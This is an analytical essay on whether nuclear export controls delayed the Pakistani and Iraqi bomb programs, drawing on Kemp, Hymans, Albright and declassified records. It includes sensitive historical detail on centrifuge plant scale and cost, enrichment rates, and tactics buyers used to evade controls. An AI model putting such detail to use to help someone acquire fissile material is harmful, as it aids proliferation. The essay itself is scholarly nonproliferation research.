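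*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Kemp illustrates how much enrichment technology changed. An early American diffusion plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and ran on one diesel generator. The comparison exaggerates the change a little because the American plant supplied material for far more than one bomb a year. Even so, diffusion plants used roughly fifty times as much electricity per unit of enrichment work (SWU) as modern centrifuges do.

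The small size also makes a secret plant hard to find. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 volume that includes a chapter by Kemp, Sokolski describes Kemp's conclusion that a state could fairly easily hide basic centrifuge enrichment from IAEA inspectors until it was ready to make weapons. Suppliers lose one of their main advantages if they cannot see what a buyer is building.

Kemp estimates that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. If it needed about 3,700 machines, the number implied by Wood and colleagues' figures for early Pakistani-type centrifuges, the budget would be about $5,400 per machine, including its share of the building and pipework. That is plausible for a simple machine made in quantity, but it leaves nothing for failed prototypes. The estimate covers only enrichment, so the program would also have to pay for the weapon and for a conversion plant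 to make the gas.

Kemp's figures for duration depend on the type of rotor. Any spinning tube vibrates violently at certain speeds. Short rotors can run below the lowest of these speeds. Longer rotors separate more uranium, but they must pass through the dangerous speeds as they start up, which takes better parts and more skill. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, reports Kemp's estimate that programs that developed the short type on their own needed two years on average. Pakistan, which dropped plans for a short machine in favour of the long design that Khan had stolen, needed six. This suggests that part of Pakistan's difficulty came from its own choice of machine, although it would have needed more rotors if it had used short ones.

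Kemp also relies on studies that the American and British governments once kept secret, including the Union Carbide report of 1960. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, released a later American study that replaced reports from 1960 and 1962. It covers the minimum time and cost of a small centrifuge plant and the industrial capability of different countries.

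The old studies also contain an argument for supplier controls. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, Union Carbide thought an underdeveloped country would need foreign help to build a plant quickly. If so, refusing that help would delay the plant.

Kemp's sample includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and never built a bomb. Its two-year average may not show how long a poorer state would need, especially one that had to work in secret. Developing a working machine is also different from making thousands of them and keeping them running for months.

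### How hard the bomb is

Hymans and Kemp both think supplier controls explain little, but they disagree sharply about how hard it is to build a bomb. Hymans calls the belief that it has become easy "proliferation determinism" and considers it deeply mistaken. Kemp thinks what was once difficult is now "surprisingly easy", provided a state knows how to run a research and development program. He identifies only Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that could not run one, and expects this problem to limit just a small subset of future bomb programs. Hymans expects it to limit most developing countries that try.

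Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because Kemp looks at whether countries mastered the centrifuge, and Hymans at whether they got a bomb. Pakistan took six years by Kemp's measure and 18 by Hymans's. In the other twelve years it had to build centrifuges in quantity, enrich enough uranium and design a weapon, and its leaders made political decisions about how fast to go. Both findings can be right if countries can master the centrifuge easily but struggle with the rest of a weapons program.

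If Hymans is right, a badly run program would have taken a long time even with free supply, so an estimate of the delay caused by controls has to subtract more years. If Kemp is right, refusing centrifuge parts cannot delay a program by much longer than it would take to develop a simple centrifuge at home. That limit holds only if the program's managers see the alternative and take it. A program that keeps trying to import parts for a difficult design can lose far more time, and whether it keeps trying depends partly on its management.

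### Separating bad management from refused supplies

Most of the states that started after 1970 were developing countries with weaker institutions, and they also faced suppliers who had begun to refuse sales. The early projects had stronger institutions and faced fewer refusals, and China, Israel and India all got foreign help. The gap between seven and seventeen years therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of bad management from the effect of refusals. Kaplow (2024) lists other changes over the nuclear age: the technology became easier to get, the strategic environment shifted, and the nonproliferation treaties and institutions appeared.

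Supplier controls and internal weaknesses also interact. Kemp concedes that technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse, and Montgomery notes that export controls can do more damage where a country struggles to make parts itself. Suppose a program has to solve 20 engineering problems with free supply, and 30 if suppliers refuse key parts. If a well-run program solves one every two months and a badly run one every six, the refusal delays the first by 20 months and the second by 60.

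| | Free supply | Parts refused | Delay from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 40 months | 60 months | 20 months |
| Badly run | 120 months | 180 months | 60 months |

The same refusal delays the badly run program three times as long as the well-run one. A badly run program that is refused parts takes 140 months longer than a well-run one with free supply. Bad management alone accounts for 80 of those months and refusal alone for 20. The other 40 arise only when both are present, so a critic of controls can reasonably attribute them to management, and a defender can reasonably attribute them to controls. This may be why both sides find support in the same histories.

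Better evidence would come from cases in which only one of the two causes changed, such as a well-run program that lost its suppliers. South Africa comes closest to this, and its five-year timeline seems to support Hymans, although he counts from the decision to build a bomb and leaves out any earlier work on enrichment. A badly run program with all the equipment it wanted would show how far supplies alone can take a state.

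It would also help to compare the same program before and after suppliers tightened their rules, for example in 1978 or 1992. If progress slowed under the same managers, the controls are the likelier cause. Kampani's question about Iraq suggests comparing different weapons programs within one country. Iraq's success with missiles and chemical weapons makes it harder to blame general incompetence for its failure to build a nuclear bomb. But that success doesn't show that controls were responsible, because fissile material is harder to make than nerve gas even without them.

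The most direct evidence would be a record of what the engineers were waiting for. If finished centrifuges sat idle because a supplier had refused to sell one foreign component, the refusal delayed the program by that long. Something else was holding the program up if the parts had arrived but stayed in their crates, as many did in Libya.

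## Pakistan: a blocked reprocessing plant and a centrifuge program that got through

Pakistan worked on both routes to fissile material at the same time. Its plutonium program depended on one large purchase, a reprocessing plant from France, which withdrew from the sale in 1978. Its enrichment program bought equipment in many small orders, and much of it had arrived before Western governments began to intervene. Comparing the two programs helps to show how much a refusal delays a buyer who has another route open.

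In January 1972, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who had just become Pakistan's leader, decided to build a nuclear bomb. A month earlier, the country had lost East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in a war with India. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the work more urgent.

### The plant France left unfinished

Pakistan had one power reactor, at Karachi, whose used fuel contained plutonium. In 1973 Bhutto's government began negotiating with a French firm for a plant at Chashma that could extract the plutonium. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) summarises an April 1978 CIA study, which found that the plant was the right size for the Karachi reactor's fuel if Pakistan ran the reactor to make as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. The IAEA inspected the reactor, so Pakistan would have had to deceive the inspectors or throw them out to divert the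 plutonium to weapons. The CIA thought a successful diversion was possible.

The United States objected to the sale and cut off development aid to Pakistan in September 1977. France also grew doubtful and proposed changing the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium that could not be used in a weapon. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, rejected the change, which convinced the French that he wanted a bomb. France withdrew in the first half of 1978 but would not say so publicly. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, a thesis based on British and American archives, explains that President Giscard d'Estaing feared his domestic opponents would use the withdrawal against him. Zia announced the cancellation himself on 23 August.

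Pakistan then tried to finish Chashma alone. A source in the French president's office told American diplomats that Pakistan had enquired in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. On 4 November 1978 the State Department asked 12 governments to make sure nobody helped. The French had left what one writer called an "empty shell", according to the National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011), and the plant stayed that way for decades.

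Pakistan eventually got its plutonium elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) dates the country's first plutonium production reactor, at Khushab, to 1998, and a smaller reprocessing plant at its nuclear research institute to 2000 or 2002. The Khushab reactor, which China helped with during the 1990s, could make about 11 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. That is enough for two or three warheads, since experts think Pakistan uses four to six kilograms in each. In 2016, Pakistan was possibly still completing the plant at Chashma.

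Besides a reprocessing plant, Pakistan needed used fuel that inspectors were not counting. In August 1981 CIA analysts considered an IAEA report that Pakistan had diverted plutonium from the Karachi reactor, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Even if the report was right, the plutonium would have stayed in the used fuel until Pakistan had a working plant to extract it.

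### Centrifuges in small orders

Khan returned from the Netherlands around 1975, about three years before France withdrew, so the enrichment program did not begin as a response to the cancellation. He brought business contacts as well as centrifuge designs. He evaded export controls by buying individual components instead of complete units, according to *Pakistan Nuclear Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. The Dutch had suspected him in 1975 but neither dismissed him nor warned Britain, their partner in Urenco. British officials were appalled when they found out four years later.

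From 1974 to 1978, American intelligence analysts assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium, as most nuclear states had, rather than enrich uranium with centrifuges. In 1974 they considered it "highly unlikely" that any country could start a secret centrifuge program without their noticing.

The first clear warning came from Emerson Electric's British subsidiary in Swindon, which had sent Pakistan small shipments of inverters in 1977. In March 1978, Craig writes, its managing director told the British Department of Energy about a new enquiry worth £2 million from a company acting for the Pakistani government. The buyer said the inverters were for a textile mill, but their specifications resembled those of the inverters in Britain's own centrifuge plant. A British diplomat in Islamabad who knew the mill reported that it had no means of spinning cloth.

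Britain could not block inverter exports by refusing a licence, because exporters did not need one. Inverters were on neither the British control list nor the NSG's trigger list. The Foreign Office asked Washington for its view at the end of March. Joseph Nye, a State Department official, questioned the quality of the intelligence, because American agencies had no evidence of their own that Pakistan was organising an enrichment program. The CIA study of April 1978 does not seem to have considered centrifuges.

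British officials also worried about jobs in Swindon and about whether a ban would do any good. An Emerson manager told the *Guardian* that Pakistan would have no difficulty getting the equipment elsewhere. The diplomat in Islamabad feared that a refusal would only make the buyers more secretive. Ministers decided in September to impose controls anyway, and the controls took effect on 9 November 1978, eight months after the managing director's warning. By then it was too late to stop Pakistan from acquiring inverters, and its engineers soon learned to copy and manufacture them.

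### Three hundred requests

The British knew that a ban by one country would achieve little, so on 26 October 1978 they began asking other suppliers to control inverters as well. The American request about Chashma followed nine days later, and the United States made some 300 demarches in less than three years. Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reviewed them in August 1981. He wrote in *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* that most went to Western European governments and that most concerned goods that existing rules did not clearly cover. Washington therefore had to persuade each government separately. Intelligence officers who learned of an order worked daily with the diplomats who drafted the requests.

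According to Williamson, the demarches were meant to delay Pakistan's program, and nobody expected them to end it. Pakistan was short of engineers, managers and skilled technicians. If it could not buy parts made to its specifications in advanced countries, it would have to make them itself, which would take its best people away from other work.

| Item | Use | Outcome by August 1981 |
|---|---|---|
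| Centrifuge bellows from France | join the sections of a rotor | France stopped 9,000 of 10,000 |
| Centrifuge rotors from Switzerland | spin the uranium gas | Swiss authorities seized about 500, the first shipment of about 6,500 |
| Inverters from West Germany | power the centrifuge motors | Bonn tightened its controls after American approaches in 1979 |
| Zirconium-making equipment from Norway | reactor fuel tubes | Norway refused |
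| Zirconium tubes and tritium targets from West Germany | reactor fuel; making tritium, which can boost a weapon's yield | Bonn agreed in April 1980 not to export them |
| Nuclear-grade calcium from France | turning uranium or plutonium compounds into metal | France controlled the only Western European supplier |
| Equipment for making reactor fuel, and for the plant that turns uranium into gas | reactor fuel; feed for centrifuges | controls were no serious impediment |

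The bellows show how much a single refusal could matter. Bellows are thin, flexible joints that help a long rotor pass through the speeds at which it vibrates violently. The early Pakistani centrifuge used three, so 10,000 would have equipped about 3,300 machines. By Wood and colleagues' figures, that is nearly enough to make material for one bomb a year. The 1,000 that got through would have equipped about 330 machines, which would have needed eleven years to make material for one bomb. But Pakistan must have found or made many more bellows, because its plant at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi, was producing bomb material within a few years.

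Williamson concluded that the campaign had been "relatively successful" against its limited aims. He estimated that it had delayed enrichment by about two years and reprocessing probably by less. The reprocessing estimate seems low given the empty building at Chashma, presumably because Williamson counted only what the demarches had achieved since November 1978, when France had already withdrawn. He also reported that a shortage of zirconium alloy had almost stopped Pakistan from making fuel outside inspection, which it could have used to produce plutonium without inspectors' knowledge.

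The two-year estimate deserves some caution. Williamson was reviewing his own agency's work, since it had initiated nearly all the demarches, and he did not explain how he arrived at the figure. The estimate also covers only the period up to August 1981. The campaign continued after that, according to Jones (1982) in *Summaries of State Dept cable traffic during 1981-1982*, but by July 1982 American intelligence had detected an upswing in Pakistan's clandestine purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Spector (1984), in *Nuclear proliferation today*, described the suppliers' efforts as "concerted (if belated)" but thought that Pakistan's plants for making bomb material were nevertheless close to completion.

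### What had already arrived

The CIA made a much gloomier assessment than Williamson, and made it earlier. On 5 December 1978, a month after the campaign began, it warned that Pakistan's purchases were "more extensive and sophisticated than previously indicated". It thought Pakistan might obtain the main missing components for a centrifuge plant despite the suppliers' best efforts. In January 1979, the CIA judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the designs and expertise critical to running the plant, that the plant might be producing enriched uranium by 1982, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program.

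This conflicts with Williamson less than it seems to. The CIA was asking whether Pakistan would get its plant, and Pakistan could have got it two years late. But the warning does suggest a limit on what the demarches could have achieved, since they came after many of the important purchases.

The CIA also overestimated Pakistan's expertise. Khan had not obtained the Dutch designs that kept centrifuges from vibrating excessively and crashing, and he could not have bought them on an open market because they were secret. His engineers had to solve the problem themselves. This work would have taken time even if suppliers had filled every order, though better parts might have made it easier. The resulting delay is hard to separate from the delay caused by missing parts.

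### Reluctant suppliers

Among the supplier governments, West Germany had the most important gap in its export controls. When American diplomats delivered the November 1978 demarche in Bonn, the official who received it doubted that Pakistan intended to finish Chashma. He was confident that his country had "more than adequate controls over exports", although Pakistani buyers had already made significant purchases there. He also worried about headlines announcing a US-West German nuclear boycott of Pakistan. The United States had to raise the issue with Bonn repeatedly, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt did not promise President Carter that he would look into stronger legal controls until May 1979.

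The Swiss argued in 1979 that the NSG's guidelines and the NPT left them little power to act. Sweden was concerned about controlling goods that weren't on any control list. Both objections were reasonable, since Washington was asking governments to block sales that their own laws allowed. When Carter's envoy Gerard Smith toured Western Europe in November 1979, he found "little enthusiasm" for the tougher American position.

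Even Britain, which had started the campaign over inverters, wanted few controls. In *Pages 35-36 from FCO 96959*, Douglas Hurd (1979), minister of state at the Foreign Office, wrote that the government should keep them to a minimum for the sake of the economy and consider whether a buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. Craig shows that British governments accepted the loss of a few million pounds' worth of inverter sales but would not give up the sale of Jaguar strike aircraft to India, a deal worth about £1 billion that made Pakistan more anxious about the neighbour it wanted the bomb to deter.

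### Help from China

China could offset Western refusals because it was outside the NSG and saw Pakistan as a counterweight to India and the Soviet Union. It had also favoured the French reprocessing plant as a way of strengthening Pakistan. In 1978 Washington misread China's intentions. The State Department told the British that it did not believe China would help Pakistan get a bomb, and it considered asking Beijing to join the campaign. Press reports from 2009 suggest that Chinese nuclear help had begun in 1976.

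NTI says that China's help to Pakistan from the late 1970s onwards included centrifuge equipment, warhead designs, highly enriched uranium and technical expertise. The Congressional Research Service cites a US Defense Department finding that China supplied nuclear material and expertise, but says only that China "may" have provided information on weapon design. Kroenig reported that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working.

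How much this help offset supplier controls depends on what it replaced. Centrifuge equipment from China would have replaced parts that France or Switzerland refused to supply. A warhead design would have sped up the first bomb with or without Western controls, because no Western government was selling one. Highly enriched uranium could have mattered most, since a large enough delivery would have let Pakistan build its first bomb without waiting for Kahuta. Neither source gives an amount or a delivery date.

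### Forecasts and actual dates

American officials made several forecasts of when Pakistan could have a bomb. In principle these could show what would have happened without controls.

| Forecast made | What American officials expected |
|---|---|
| August 1974 | no weapons before 1980, and only with extensive foreign help |
| December 1975 | a device as early as 1978, if Pakistan had a reprocessing plant |
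| April 1978 | even a crude device "probably many years away" |
| Early 1979 | plutonium for one device by 1982; a test with enriched uranium in 1983 or, more likely, 1984 |
| 1982 | a test feasible in late 1983 or 1984 |
| 1985 | enough highly enriched uranium for a device in a year or two |

Measuring the delay from the December 1975 forecast would overstate the controls' effect. Pakistan had no bomb until at least six years after the forecast date of 1978, but that date was an estimate of the earliest technically feasible one. The forecast gave similar dates for Taiwan, Argentina, South Korea, Brazil, Yugoslavia and Iran, none of which has built a bomb. The April 1978 study errs the other way, because it overlooked the enrichment program.

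The early 1979 forecast is the most useful because the forecasters knew about both routes and the campaign had hardly begun. But they already expected some controls, so even this forecast does not quite describe a program with free supply.

Accounts also differ on what Pakistan achieved and when. A. Q. Khan said enrichment began in 1978 and produced highly enriched uranium in 1983. According to Feroz Khan, a former official of the Pakistani body that manages the arsenal, the country had a device suitable for testing by the end of 1984, though it was so large that only a cargo aircraft could carry it. American officials put the date later. In 1985 they thought Pakistan probably had a workable design but not yet enough uranium. In a 1986 memorandum, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency stated that Pakistan had produced enough for one or more devices. By 1987 it could make enough for one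 bomb a year.

A. Q. Khan had reason to claim an early success for his own plant, so his dates may be unreliable. By his dates, Pakistan met the 1979 forecast, but by the American dates it was about two years late.

Pakistan tested in May 1998 in response to Indian tests earlier that month, more than a decade after it could have built a device, so the test date does not show how long the delay was. Pakistan also had a reason not to test during the 1980s, because the United States had waived its aid sanctions over the Afghan war on the understanding that Pakistan would not test. If a usable weapon means one that a fighter aircraft could deliver, Pakistan did not have one until 1995, according to Feroz Khan.

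### The delay to plutonium

France cancelled the Chashma reprocessing plant in 1978. Its working substitute, the Khushab reactor together with the small reprocessing plant, was ready 22 to 24 years later, in 2000 or 2002.

Nobody knows when France would have finished the plant. The building was still a shell in 1978, so three to seven more years seems a reasonable estimate of the time Pakistan needed anyway. On that estimate, Pakistan would have had plutonium between 1981 and 1985. The delay to the plutonium route is therefore between 15 years (22 minus 7) and 21 years (24 minus 3).

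The refusal to supply a reprocessing plant explains only part of Pakistan's two-decade wait for one. In 1978 the CIA thought Pakistan might build a crude plant of its own in about five years, but the government had much less reason to hurry once the centrifuge plant at Kahuta was producing bomb material. A country with no other route to a bomb would probably have pushed harder and had a shorter delay.

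The long wait did affect the arsenal. By one unofficial estimate, Pakistan had produced about 3,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by 2016 but only about 200 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for 150 to 200 uranium warheads, at 15 to 20 kilograms each, and 33 to 50 plutonium warheads, at four to six kilograms each.

### The delay to the first bomb

The date of Pakistan's first bomb depends on the blocked items, which were the Chashma plant and the centrifuge parts, and on the bomb's design. The design was ready sometime between 1983, when Pakistan may have begun testing a device without its fissile core, and the end of 1984, the date Feroz Khan gives. The uranium was ready in 1983 by Khan's account and in 1986 by the American one. Both columns below use Williamson's estimate that the demarches delayed enrichment by two years and take the plutonium dates from the Chashma calculation.

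| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design ready | end of 1984 | 1983 |
| Enriched uranium for one bomb, as it happened | 1983 | 1986 |
| Enriched uranium for one bomb, free supply | 1981 | 1984 |
| Plutonium for one bomb, free supply | 1985 | 1981 |
| First bomb, as it happened | end of 1984 | 1986 |
| First bomb, free supply | end of 1984 | 1983 |
| Delay to the first bomb | none | 3 years |

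In the low estimate, Pakistan finished the design last, so getting uranium or plutonium earlier would have made no difference. In the high estimate, the material came last, and unrestricted supply would have brought it forward to 1981, but Pakistan would still have had to wait until 1983 for the design.

In the high estimate, the two refusals together delayed the bomb by three years, but either one alone would have delayed it by at most one. If France had cancelled the plant but every centrifuge part had arrived, enriched uranium would have been ready in 1984 and the bomb would have come one year late. If suppliers had refused the parts but France had finished the plant, plutonium would have been ready in 1981 and the bomb would not have been delayed.

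The upper figure rests on two assumptions. The first is that Pakistan would have broken its inspection agreements to use plutonium from Chashma. If it had kept to them, its earliest material without supplier controls would have been enriched uranium in 1984, and the delay would fall to two years. The second is that the designers, who had already started by 1978 according to American intelligence, would have worked no faster if they had expected material sooner. If they could have finished by 1981, the delay would rise to five years.

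Supplier controls therefore seem to have delayed Pakistan's first bomb by zero to three years, with five possible but unlikely. The lower half of that range is more likely, because crashing centrifuges, not the controls, probably caused part of Williamson's two-year delay, and because Chinese uranium may have been available before Kahuta had produced enough. On this estimate, the controls kept Pakistan from plutonium for 15 years or more and delayed its first bomb by perhaps a year or two.

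## Iraq: heavy imports and no bomb by 1991

Unlike Pakistan, which built a bomb although suppliers refused it much of what it wanted, Iraq found suppliers mostly willing to sell. During the 1980s it spent more than a billion dollars, much of it in Europe, on enriching uranium, but it still had no bomb in January 1991, when American and allied aircraft began destroying its plants. Its purchases are unusually well documented. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (Albright 2001) explains that after the war the UN Security Council forced Iraq to dismantle its program, and IAEA inspectors obtained purchasing information from the government and checked it against suppliers' records.

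### The reactor Israel bombed

Iraq first tried to get plutonium. It wanted a French gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France instead agreed to sell it a research reactor, later called Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium. Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, before it started running.

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year. The Israelis put it at about 8 kilograms, the French at 4, Iraqi scientists at 2 and the CIA at 1. Making the 5 kilograms needed for a bomb would have taken about seven and a half months on the Israeli figure and five years on the CIA's. All these estimates assume that nobody would have intervened, and Reiter thinks someone would have. French technicians worked at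 the site every day. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied.

Jeremy Tamsett argues that the strike delayed Iraq by years because it forced a switch from plutonium to enrichment, which proved harder. Reiter replies that it made Saddam Hussein more determined and moved the program out of inspectors' sight. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the strike led Iraq to start a secret weapons program but left it with a slower and more difficult route.

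Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, said that in 1979, before the strike, Saddam gave the order to build a bomb. Some former colleagues and inspectors thought Hamza exaggerated. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the strike can't have delayed a weapons program by much, because Iraq hardly had one at the time.

France declined to rebuild Osirak. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had realised by 1985 that it could not buy a replacement. It began designing its own reactor but stopped in 1988 because it lacked heavy water and the enrichment projects needed the same workshops and experts.

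### An old method on no control list

In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium and recommended electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A machine called a separator turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and bends it with a large magnet. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve than the uranium-238 atoms, so the two kinds land in different places. The method is expensive, needs many workers and wastes uranium.

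Albright (2002), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, lists the scientists' reasons for choosing electromagnetic isotope separation, a slow way to enrich uranium. The United States had declassified much of the technology, so the open literature described it well. Iraqi workshops could make the main equipment for prototypes, which had no fast-moving parts, and no export control list covered that equipment. Gaseous diffusion came second, partly because it needed many controlled items that Iraq could not make, and the scientists thought centrifuges too difficult. Supplier controls therefore made a slow method more attractive before anyone had refused Iraq a part. The scientists might well have chosen it without controls, since an inexperienced team could master it more easily.

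Research began in 1982, but Iraq did not hire a Yugoslav firm to put up the buildings for its first production plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, until 1987. Iraq planned to install 90 separators there and make 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, the amount it estimated one bomb would need. It had installed eight by September 1990. In November, their best month, those eight produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, roughly a twentieth of their design output.

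Tarmiya and the research centre at Tuwaitha made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium. Tarmiya's output averaged 4 percent uranium-235 and Tuwaitha's 7.2 percent, so the total contained only about 73 grams of uranium-235. A bomb, by Iraq's measure, needed nearly 200 times as much. About 7 grams of the uranium was enriched above 20 percent, and none was weapons-grade. If the program cost $1 billion, it spent about $750,000 per gram of enriched uranium, although much of the money went on buildings and machines that it never used. Reiter gives a far higher cost, $10 billion, for the expanded nuclear program after 1981.

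Iraq faced almost no restrictions on supplies for electromagnetic separation, but its Tarmiya plant was still at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The parts that produced the beam were unreliable, manufacturers had made poor components for the vacuum chambers, and the plant was short of trained staff. Albright does not list a refused sale among the main causes of the delay.

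Some of the trouble came from the people in charge. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the enrichment program, and Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the gaseous diffusion work, were bitter rivals. In 1987 Obeidi's group moved to a separate site and later reported to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. According to Hamza, the program made its few grams of more highly enriched uranium in 1989 as a trick to quiet Jafar's critics. Hamza may not be reliable here, but the production records fit his account, because the program made this uranium in a single period and never made more.

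### Centrifuges with German help

Obeidi's group turned to centrifuges in August 1987. Kamel's organisation was already buying machinery for missiles from German firms, and one of them, H+H Metalform, became the group's main link to centrifuge experts. It had seven employees and sales of about a million marks in 1984. Iraq gave it a contract worth 27.4 million marks in 1987. When banks would not finance the work, Iraq lent the firm the money and took a half share in it for ten years.

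In August 1988 the German engineer Bruno Stemmler brought secret centrifuge drawings to Baghdad. He also gave the Iraqis about 70 classified reports, and another German, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 90 more and about 40 finished rotors. With so much German help, Iraq could turn down A.Q. Khan's offer of centrifuge parts and blueprints, which it feared was a sting, according to Wood and colleagues.

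Iraq ordered components for 50 test centrifuges from C. Plath and Ro-Sch in West Germany, Matrix Churchill in Britain and Schaublin in Switzerland, sometimes requesting them as samples of what a machine tool could do. In 1989 about 20 Iraqis took courses at Interatom, a German firm that built enrichment equipment for Urenco, and secretly copied the layout of centrifuge piping there. Iraq also acquired 100 tonnes of the high-strength steel that centrifuge rotors need, according to the IAEA (1997).

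Iraq's program managers feared that suppliers would stop selling, so they ordered materials and factory equipment before they had a working design, although they knew that some of it would become useless. The prospect of controls made the program more wasteful, but it also meant that many key items arrived before governments tightened their rules.

Iraq started work on a modern type of centrifuge in the spring of 1988 and was testing one with uranium gas by July 1990. This took a little over two years, about Kemp's average for countries that developed a short-rotor machine without help. Iraq had weaker industry than many of those countries, so help from the Germans probably saved it time. The machine's best result was 1.9 SWU a year. At that rate, Iraq would have needed about 1,600 machines to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a year, which it put at 15 kilograms. Iraqi engineers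 expected to reject a large share of the machines they made.

### What Iraq could not buy

| Item | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-graphite reactor | France sold a research reactor instead | no efficient source of plutonium |
| Replacement for Osirak | France declined to rebuild it | Iraq tried to design its own reactor, then stopped |
| Low-enriched uranium free of inspection | Iraq tried to get it through Brazil and failed | slower start expected at Tarmiya |
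| Components for 50 centrifuges | tighter controls stopped some of them | enough arrived for research |
| Second series of Interatom courses | the firm cancelled it as German officials grew suspicious | less training in 1990 |
| German control unit for a rotor-making machine | the export licence came late | months of delay |
| Advanced laser instruments | controls and several suppliers' refusals kept them out | hindered a minor enrichment project |

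West German controls were weak even when a company understood what it was selling. In 1987 Iraqi officials asked Degussa and Leybold for a foundry to shape metal, supposedly tungsten. According to Hamza, the companies said openly that they knew the real purpose and helped find cover stories for some of the equipment. They offered the foundry for about $120 million, or $200 million with the buildings.

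Iraq turned the offer down. Officials feared that a German-built foundry would reveal the site, and one of the Iraqi negotiators went to jail. Iraq later bought foundry equipment piece by piece from several countries, using the German bid as a guide. The seller had been willing, so some of the resulting delay came from Iraq's need for secrecy, which the Israeli strike had increased, rather than from supplier controls.

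### How close Iraq was

Estimates of how close Iraq came to a bomb depend partly on which uranium they assume it would have used. Besides the tiny amount it had enriched itself, Iraq had 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and the IAEA inspected. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, Kamel ordered a crash program to turn this fuel into a bomb within six months.

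Shortly before the war, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that by the most trustworthy estimates Iraq could use its French uranium to build a primitive device, deliverable by truck, within a few months. Inspectors later concluded that the crash program could not have met its six-month deadline. Several thought Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991, perhaps by midyear, if it had solved the remaining problems with its design.

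The IAEA found that by January 1991 Iraq was able to recover the uranium from the fuel, so Hymans understates the crash program's progress in saying it made almost none. The claim that Iraq was months away from a bomb slightly overestimated Iraqi engineers but was not absurd. It applied only to one bomb, or two at most, made from material that suppliers had already delivered.

For uranium that Iraq enriched itself, the dates were later.

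| Basis of the estimate | When Iraq would have had enough for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Iraq's own plan of 1988 | 1991 |
| Tarmiya, best case, starting from low-enriched uranium | first half of 1992 |
| Tarmiya, best case, starting from natural uranium | mid-1993 |
| Tarmiya, allowing for its technical problems | at least a year or two after the best case |
| Tarmiya and centrifuges together | 1995 |

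All but the first of these dates are Albright's, and others came to similar conclusions. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* put Iraq roughly two years from a bomb made in its own plants. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) projected that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Albright reports that the head of Iraq's centrifuge program was more pessimistic and thought Iraq was unlikely to have 1,000 machines running before 1997 or 1998. The program head gave no documents to support this, and Iraqi officials had reason to play down what they had achieved.

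The 1995 date assumes that Tarmiya would have reached about 10 kilograms a year by then, although its separators had never come near their design output. Hymans thinks even the IAEA's estimate of the earliest possible date, which Washington dismissed as complacent, was too early. He blames the program's slow progress on leaders who distrusted and divided their scientists and relied on exploitative foreign suppliers.

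Hymans also rejects asking when Iraq would have succeeded without the war. He argues that Saddam's personality and political needs drove him to invade Kuwait, so a peaceful Iraq would have been a very different country. He adds that Saddam had basically given up on his scientists by then, since he invaded without waiting for a bomb. The crash program is evidence against that claim, because the government ordered it within weeks of the invasion. His argument about a peaceful Iraq is a fair warning that the 1995 date assumes a program that probably could not have existed, but an estimate of delay still needs such a date.

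### Controls, management, the strike and the war

Albright estimated that Iraq would have missed its 1991 target by about four years even without a war. Supplier controls explain at most two of those years, and possibly none. The rest came from bad management, inexperience and weak industry, which are hard to separate. A better manager might have avoided the feud between Jafar and Obeidi, for example, but would still have had to train staff and improve the workshops. The target was also ambitious, because Iraq's planners assumed that Tarmiya would work nearly as designed from the start.

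The 1981 strike on Osirak helps explain why Iraq was enriching uranium at all, in secret and with a slow method, but it can't explain why Iraq missed a target it set seven years later. Without the strike, Osirak would probably have produced little plutonium before inspectors or the French noticed. In that case Iraq might have started enrichment later, so the strike may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

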